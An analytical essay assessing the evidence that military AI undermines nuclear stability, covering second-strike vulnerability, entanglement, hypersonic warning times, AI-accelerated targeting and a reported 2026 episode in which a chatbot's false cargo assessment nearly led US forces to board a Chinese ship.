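There is good evidence that people worry AI could weaken a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A 2018 report from Tsinghua University in Beijing described China and Russia as increasingly concerned that technology for tracking mobile launchers would threaten their ability to retaliate "once it reaches maturity". A British parliamentary committee acknowledged in 2023 that AI might threaten second-strike forces and make an adversary more likely to use nuclear weapons first. In May 2024 a report from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory argued that the United States needed mobile land-based missiles because AI, better sensors and autonomous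 vehicles might expose its submarines. If American specialists worry about the world's most capable submarine force, weaker states are unlikely to feel safer. However, none of the three documents records a government's decision to change its forces because of AI.

### Chinese silos and Russian doctrine

Commercial satellite images from 2021 showed around 300 new missile silos under construction in China's northern deserts. The Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military describe a move towards "early warning counterstrike", in which China would launch after detecting an attack but before the first warheads exploded. China does not deny the construction but says little about its launch posture, so the evidence for the move to early warning counterstrike comes mostly from American intelligence.

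One would expect both changes from a state that had lost confidence in its second strike, but they are weak evidence about AI. Planning for the silos must have begun well before 2021, and in 2018 the researchers at Tsinghua still regarded AI tracking as immature. By then, Chinese experts had complained for many years about American missile defences and accurate conventional weapons, which threaten a small arsenal with or without AI. Beijing may also want a larger arsenal for status, or to deter American intervention in a war over Taiwan. AI could have strengthened the case for the build-up, but the timing can be explained without it.

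Russia's nuclear doctrine is easier to examine because Moscow publishes it. The November 2024 version allows nuclear use after reliable information about a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or hypersonic weapons that cross the Russian border. Like the 2020 version, it also covers attacks on facilities whose loss would disrupt nuclear retaliation. Both provisions reflect worries about losing nuclear forces to conventional weapons, but the text does not mention AI. When Putin presented Poseidon and other new nuclear weapons in 2018, he blamed America's 2002 withdrawal from the treaty that had limited missile defences.

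AI may have played a small part in Pakistan's work on putting several warheads on each medium-range missile. The work is partly meant to get past Indian missile defences, which Su and colleagues say incorporate AI. Pakistan would have had much the same reason for it if the interceptors had used older software.

States respond to perceived vulnerability by building more weapons and planning to launch sooner. How much AI contributes to this response is unknown, but missile defence and conventional precision weapons explain more of the changes made so far than AI does.

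### Strikes on systems that serve two purposes

James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gave the best-known account of entanglement in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018). He starts from the fact that some systems that support nuclear forces are also useful in a conventional war. American early-warning satellites, for example, can detect conventional missiles as well as nuclear ones, and help defences intercept them.

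An enemy whose conventional missiles keep failing to get through therefore has a good military reason to blind the satellites, even if it doesn't intend to use nuclear weapons. But Washington would lose part of its ability to see a nuclear attack coming, and could not be sure why. It might mistake the strike for the start of a nuclear war, an error that Acton calls misinterpreted warning.

Even if American leaders understood the enemy's motive correctly, the danger might remain. With their sensors failing, they could worry that they would soon be unable to limit the damage from a later nuclear attack, which would give them a reason to act while they still could.

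Something close to part of this happened in May 2024, when Ukrainian drones hit a radar station near Armavir in southern Russia that belongs to the country's network for detecting ballistic missiles. A few days later Ukraine targeted another such station near Orsk, near the Kazakh border. An American official told the Washington Post that the stations had not supported Russia's war. A Ukrainian official said that Russia used them to monitor Ukrainian drones and missiles, which would have given Ukraine an ordinary military reason to attack them. Russia's doctrine already listed attacks of this kind among the conditions for nuclear use.

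Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. It still had other radars and its warning satellites, and it had no reason to expect a nuclear strike from Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons. An American missile hitting the same radar during a war between Russia and NATO would have been much harder to dismiss. The case shows that states will attack shared warning systems and that observers may disagree about whether a system is shared, but it is not evidence that such an attack leads to nuclear use.

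There is also no good public evidence that AI chose those targets. AI would most likely contribute to entanglement by increasing the number of targets struck. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that American forces used Palantir's Maven, an AI command system, to strike 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran. If one target in 1,000 had an unnoticed nuclear role, and the errors were independent, a day with 1,000 targets would have a 63% chance of including at least one. A day with 50 targets would have about a 5% chance.

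One of the 1,000 targets was an elementary school in Minab, where the strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The likely cause was outdated data, and Maven's role is still in question. Targeting data could also omit a target's link to nuclear forces. That omission may be harder to find, because states have strong reasons to hide how their nuclear command works.

Software could also reduce this danger. A program can check every proposed target against a list of forbidden sites without tiring. After Minab, Palantir made changes meant to have Maven re-examine the underlying intelligence before recommending a strike. But the list is limited by what the attacker knows, and there are few signs that nuclear-armed rivals will tell one another which sites to include.

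### How much time do manoeuvring missiles take away?

Singer's main worry about speed is boost-glide weapons. A rocket carries a glider to a great height and releases it, and the glider manoeuvres through the upper atmosphere at several kilometres a second. Singer names Russia's Avangard, China's DF-27 and America's Dark Eagle. He writes in AI Frontiers that leaders traditionally had "roughly 15–30 minutes" to verify an attack and weigh a response, and that a hypersonic weapon cuts this to less than ten minutes.

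The traditional figure seems too high because it is roughly a missile's whole flight time. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide even in an attack with ordinary ballistic missiles. The single-digit minutes that Singer attributes to hypersonic weapons already existed during the Cold War.

Glide weapons do shorten one part of the process. A ground radar cannot see below the horizon, and the distance at which an object at height h comes into view is roughly

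√(2Rh),

where R is the Earth's radius, about 6,371 kilometres. A ballistic warhead 1,000 kilometres up comes into view from about 3,600 kilometres away, some ten minutes before impact. A glider at a height of 50 kilometres appears at about 800 kilometres. At three kilometres a second, it arrives less than four and a half minutes later. (This assumes a radar beside the target. Radars nearer the enemy would see both weapons sooner.)

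But the rocket that launches a glider burns as brightly as other large rockets, so infrared satellites can detect it at the start. Singer himself notes that gliders do not fly substantially faster than intercontinental missiles. At an average of five kilometres a second, a glider would need about 33 minutes to cover 10,000 kilometres. The first warning would therefore come as early as before. Leaders would have less time between radar confirmation and impact, and they would learn later where the weapon was going. This matters for a system that relies on comparing infrared with radar, but the loss is smaller than a fall from 30 minutes to under ten, and newer satellites that can follow a glider in flight should recover some of it.

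AI contributes less to the danger of hypersonic weapons than Singer suggests. He describes them as using "AI-enabled technologies" for steering and navigation, and modern ones may well do so. But America's Pershing II missile carried a warhead that could steer itself to its target in the 1980s, and the US Army flew a glide weapon about 3,700 kilometres across the Pacific in November 2011, before the boom in deep learning. Regulating hypersonic weapons, as Singer recommends, might be a good idea, but their danger comes mostly from rockets, heat-resistant materials and conventional guidance, so attributing all of it to AI would be double counting.

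The shortest warning time in a recent crisis came in May 2025, when India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistan, one of them at Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. Su and colleagues report that, according to an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether that missile carried a nuclear warhead. They describe the missiles as having AI-based guidance and target recognition.

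A BrahMos flies at almost three times the speed of sound, so it covers about 30 to 45 kilometres in that time. The warning was short because the missile is fast and the two countries are close together, and the BrahMos had been in Indian service for well over a decade. AI may have made the missile more accurate, but it would have arrived just as quickly without AI. The figure also comes from a government with an interest in making India's attack look reckless. Even so, a conventional missile hit a base near nuclear command centres in a war between two nuclear-armed states. Su and colleagues think this gives Pakistan a significant incentive to use more AI to speed up its own response, which would make AI a consequence of short warning rather than its cause.

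### Do war plans already allow for defeat?

AI's effect on the pace of conventional war is better documented, and the first day of bombing in Iran is an example. The fear is that a nuclear-armed state under such an attack could lose its air defences, headquarters and communications within days or hours. Its leaders might then adopt launch on warning or pre-delegation because they expect to lose before they can make a reasoned decision.

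Speed also affects how people think. Singer notes that leaders tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. Some of the most dangerous American proposals in the Cuban Missile Crisis came in its early days and were dropped only because there was time to argue about them.

Horowitz answers that countries' nuclear war plans already allow for conventional defeat, often when time is short, so a rapid defeat would not necessarily undermine deterrence. This is partly persuasive, because a government that has considered a rapid defeat is less likely to panic than one that hasn't. NATO, for example, spent decades planning for a Soviet advance that might have overrun West Germany quickly.

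But planning for defeat can make nuclear use more orderly without making it less likely. If a plan calls for nuclear strikes once the army is collapsing, a faster collapse brings that moment forward and leaves less time for a ceasefire. A plan also depends on leaders knowing what is happening. Horowitz concedes that command systems shared by conventional and nuclear forces complicate his reply, because even a conventional conflict could put nuclear systems at risk. Leaders might then face defeat and lose their nuclear communications at the same time.

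Fast targeting does not guarantee a fast defeat. After five weeks of bombing, American intelligence judged that about half of Iran's missile launchers were still intact. A large nuclear-armed state with better air defences would presumably hold out longer. No AI-equipped military has yet rapidly defeated a nuclear-armed state in a conventional war, so nobody has seen whether the pressure would be as great as the theory predicts.

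### The Chinese ship

The clearest case of AI pushing people towards a clash between nuclear powers involved no nuclear forces. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported it for CNN on 18 September 2026 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, relying on four unnamed people familiar with the episode.

In the spring, during the war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command was looking into the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The analyst entered intelligence about the ship's manifest, from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii, into a chatbot, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026). The chatbot combined public sources with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

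The analyst did not notice the error and used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an intelligence report, which then circulated within the military. Schuler (2026) writes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the familiar format apparently made the analysis look like any other intelligence product.

Commanders believed the report and began preparing to intercept the ship. Two of the four sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and aircraft had taken off. Officials looked more closely at the intelligence only when the operation was about to begin. They found that the analyst had relied on a chatbot that had misidentified the cargo, and they called the operation off. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's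 *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's requests for comment. US Central Command, whose area includes the Middle East, did not immediately respond either, according to an AFP story in The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). China's state-run Global Times published a response by Feng (2026), *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*. It quotes no Chinese official, but it does quote a scholar who wants the two countries to agree on ways to stop technical failures from becoming security crises. He thinks they could do this without sharing algorithms or military models.

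CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The uncertainty about the cargo makes it hard to tell whether the chatbot invented its conclusion or drew a bad inference from an ambiguous manifest. The public accounts also leave out who ordered the closer look, what made them suspicious, how senior the commanders were and whether Beijing knew anything at the time. Nearly all the other articles about the episode repeat CNN, so they do not add independent confirmation.

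### How close did it come to war?

In the alarming reading of the episode, a chatbot's mistake sent American forces towards a Chinese ship and nobody questioned it until aircraft were in the air. Keating argues that the episode shows the limits of keeping humans in the loop. People made every decision, and the pledge by Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons would not have applied. Keating also calls it an apparent textbook case of automation bias, which is plausible but not certain, because outsiders don't know whether the analyst had other evidence and ignored it.

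CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before and that the armed forces have no common guidelines for catching them, according to The Maritime Executive. Schuler adds that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different AI systems and safety procedures. The check that caught this error seems to have depended on particular officials becoming curious at the right moment.

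The incident can be read as reassuring because people checked and stopped the operation before anyone boarded the ship. The Maritime Executive calls the result "merely a misuse of resources". There is also no evidence that Chinese forces moved. American troops were preparing to board a cargo ship, which is far less serious than a confrontation between two navies.

Earlier mistakes suggest that even a boarding would probably not have led to war. In 1993 American intelligence wrongly concluded that a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. US Navy ships followed it for weeks, until an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. According to the US, intelligence officers had mistaken the embassy for a Yugoslav arms agency. Relations suffered badly, but neither government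 moved towards war. Both errors happened without modern AI. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that there were always bad intelligence officers. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment and harder to see where the data came from.

Suppose a mistaken boarding could lead to nuclear use only through four steps: armed resistance, Chinese military retaliation, a wider war and a decision to go nuclear. If each step had a one-in-ten chance of following the last, the chance of nuclear use would be one in 10,000. With a one-in-five chance at each step, it would be one in 625. If one such boarding happened every year, the annual risk would be 0.01% or 0.16%. The median expert in the Open Nuclear Network survey gave a risk of nuclear catastrophe from all causes equivalent to about 0.25% a year. The risk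 from this kind of error could therefore be negligible or a large part of the total, depending on guesses that nobody can test.

The way the episode ended is only partly reassuring, mainly because officials had time to check the report. A cargo ship is slow, and they could probably have delayed the boarding by a day with little harm. They could go back to the original intelligence and ask how the analyst had reached the conclusion. A president with a few minutes to respond to a missile warning would not have time to do that. The same kind of false report would be much more dangerous if it concerned, for example, nuclear warheads leaving a storage site during a war.

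An enemy could also try to cause such an error deliberately. Singer writes in AI Frontiers that Chinese wargames have practised ways to "break intelligence", with AI systems on each side distorting what the other perceives. He adds that American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images online. Forging a cargo manifest is an old trick, but a chatbot that summarises thousands of documents might pass the forgery on without raising the doubts an experienced analyst would. In the Global Times, Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, recommended the traditional remedy of checking information against several sources.

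### Which steps have actually happened?

Military AI has helped produce very large numbers of targets in a short time and, according to CNN, a false intelligence report that led forces to move. States have used conventional weapons to attack early-warning radars and a base near nuclear command centres. They have also enlarged their arsenals and changed their doctrines because they feared losing their ability to retaliate. The link between these two sets of events is weak, because AI's part was small or unknown in the cases that involved nuclear forces.

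No one has seen a crisis that AI made worse lead to a decision to use nuclear weapons, so this last step is entirely inferred. It would be strange to wait for such a case before taking the danger seriously, but without one, sceptics can reasonably point out that missile defence, geography and fast missiles explain much of what writers attribute to AI. They can also point out that leaders have lived through worse intelligence errors without going to war, and that Russia and Pakistan both held back after attacks that theorists would have considered very dangerous.

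The case against the sceptics would be considerably stronger if internal documents, rather than a speech, showed that a nuclear-armed state had shortened its launch procedures because of an enemy's AI. Sceptics could cite a government that learned of an opponent's new AI tracking system and left its nuclear posture unchanged. Neither kind of evidence is likely to become public soon. Until then, human control over launch does little to settle whether AI can destabilise a crisis, because people controlled the nuclear weapons throughout all of these episodes.
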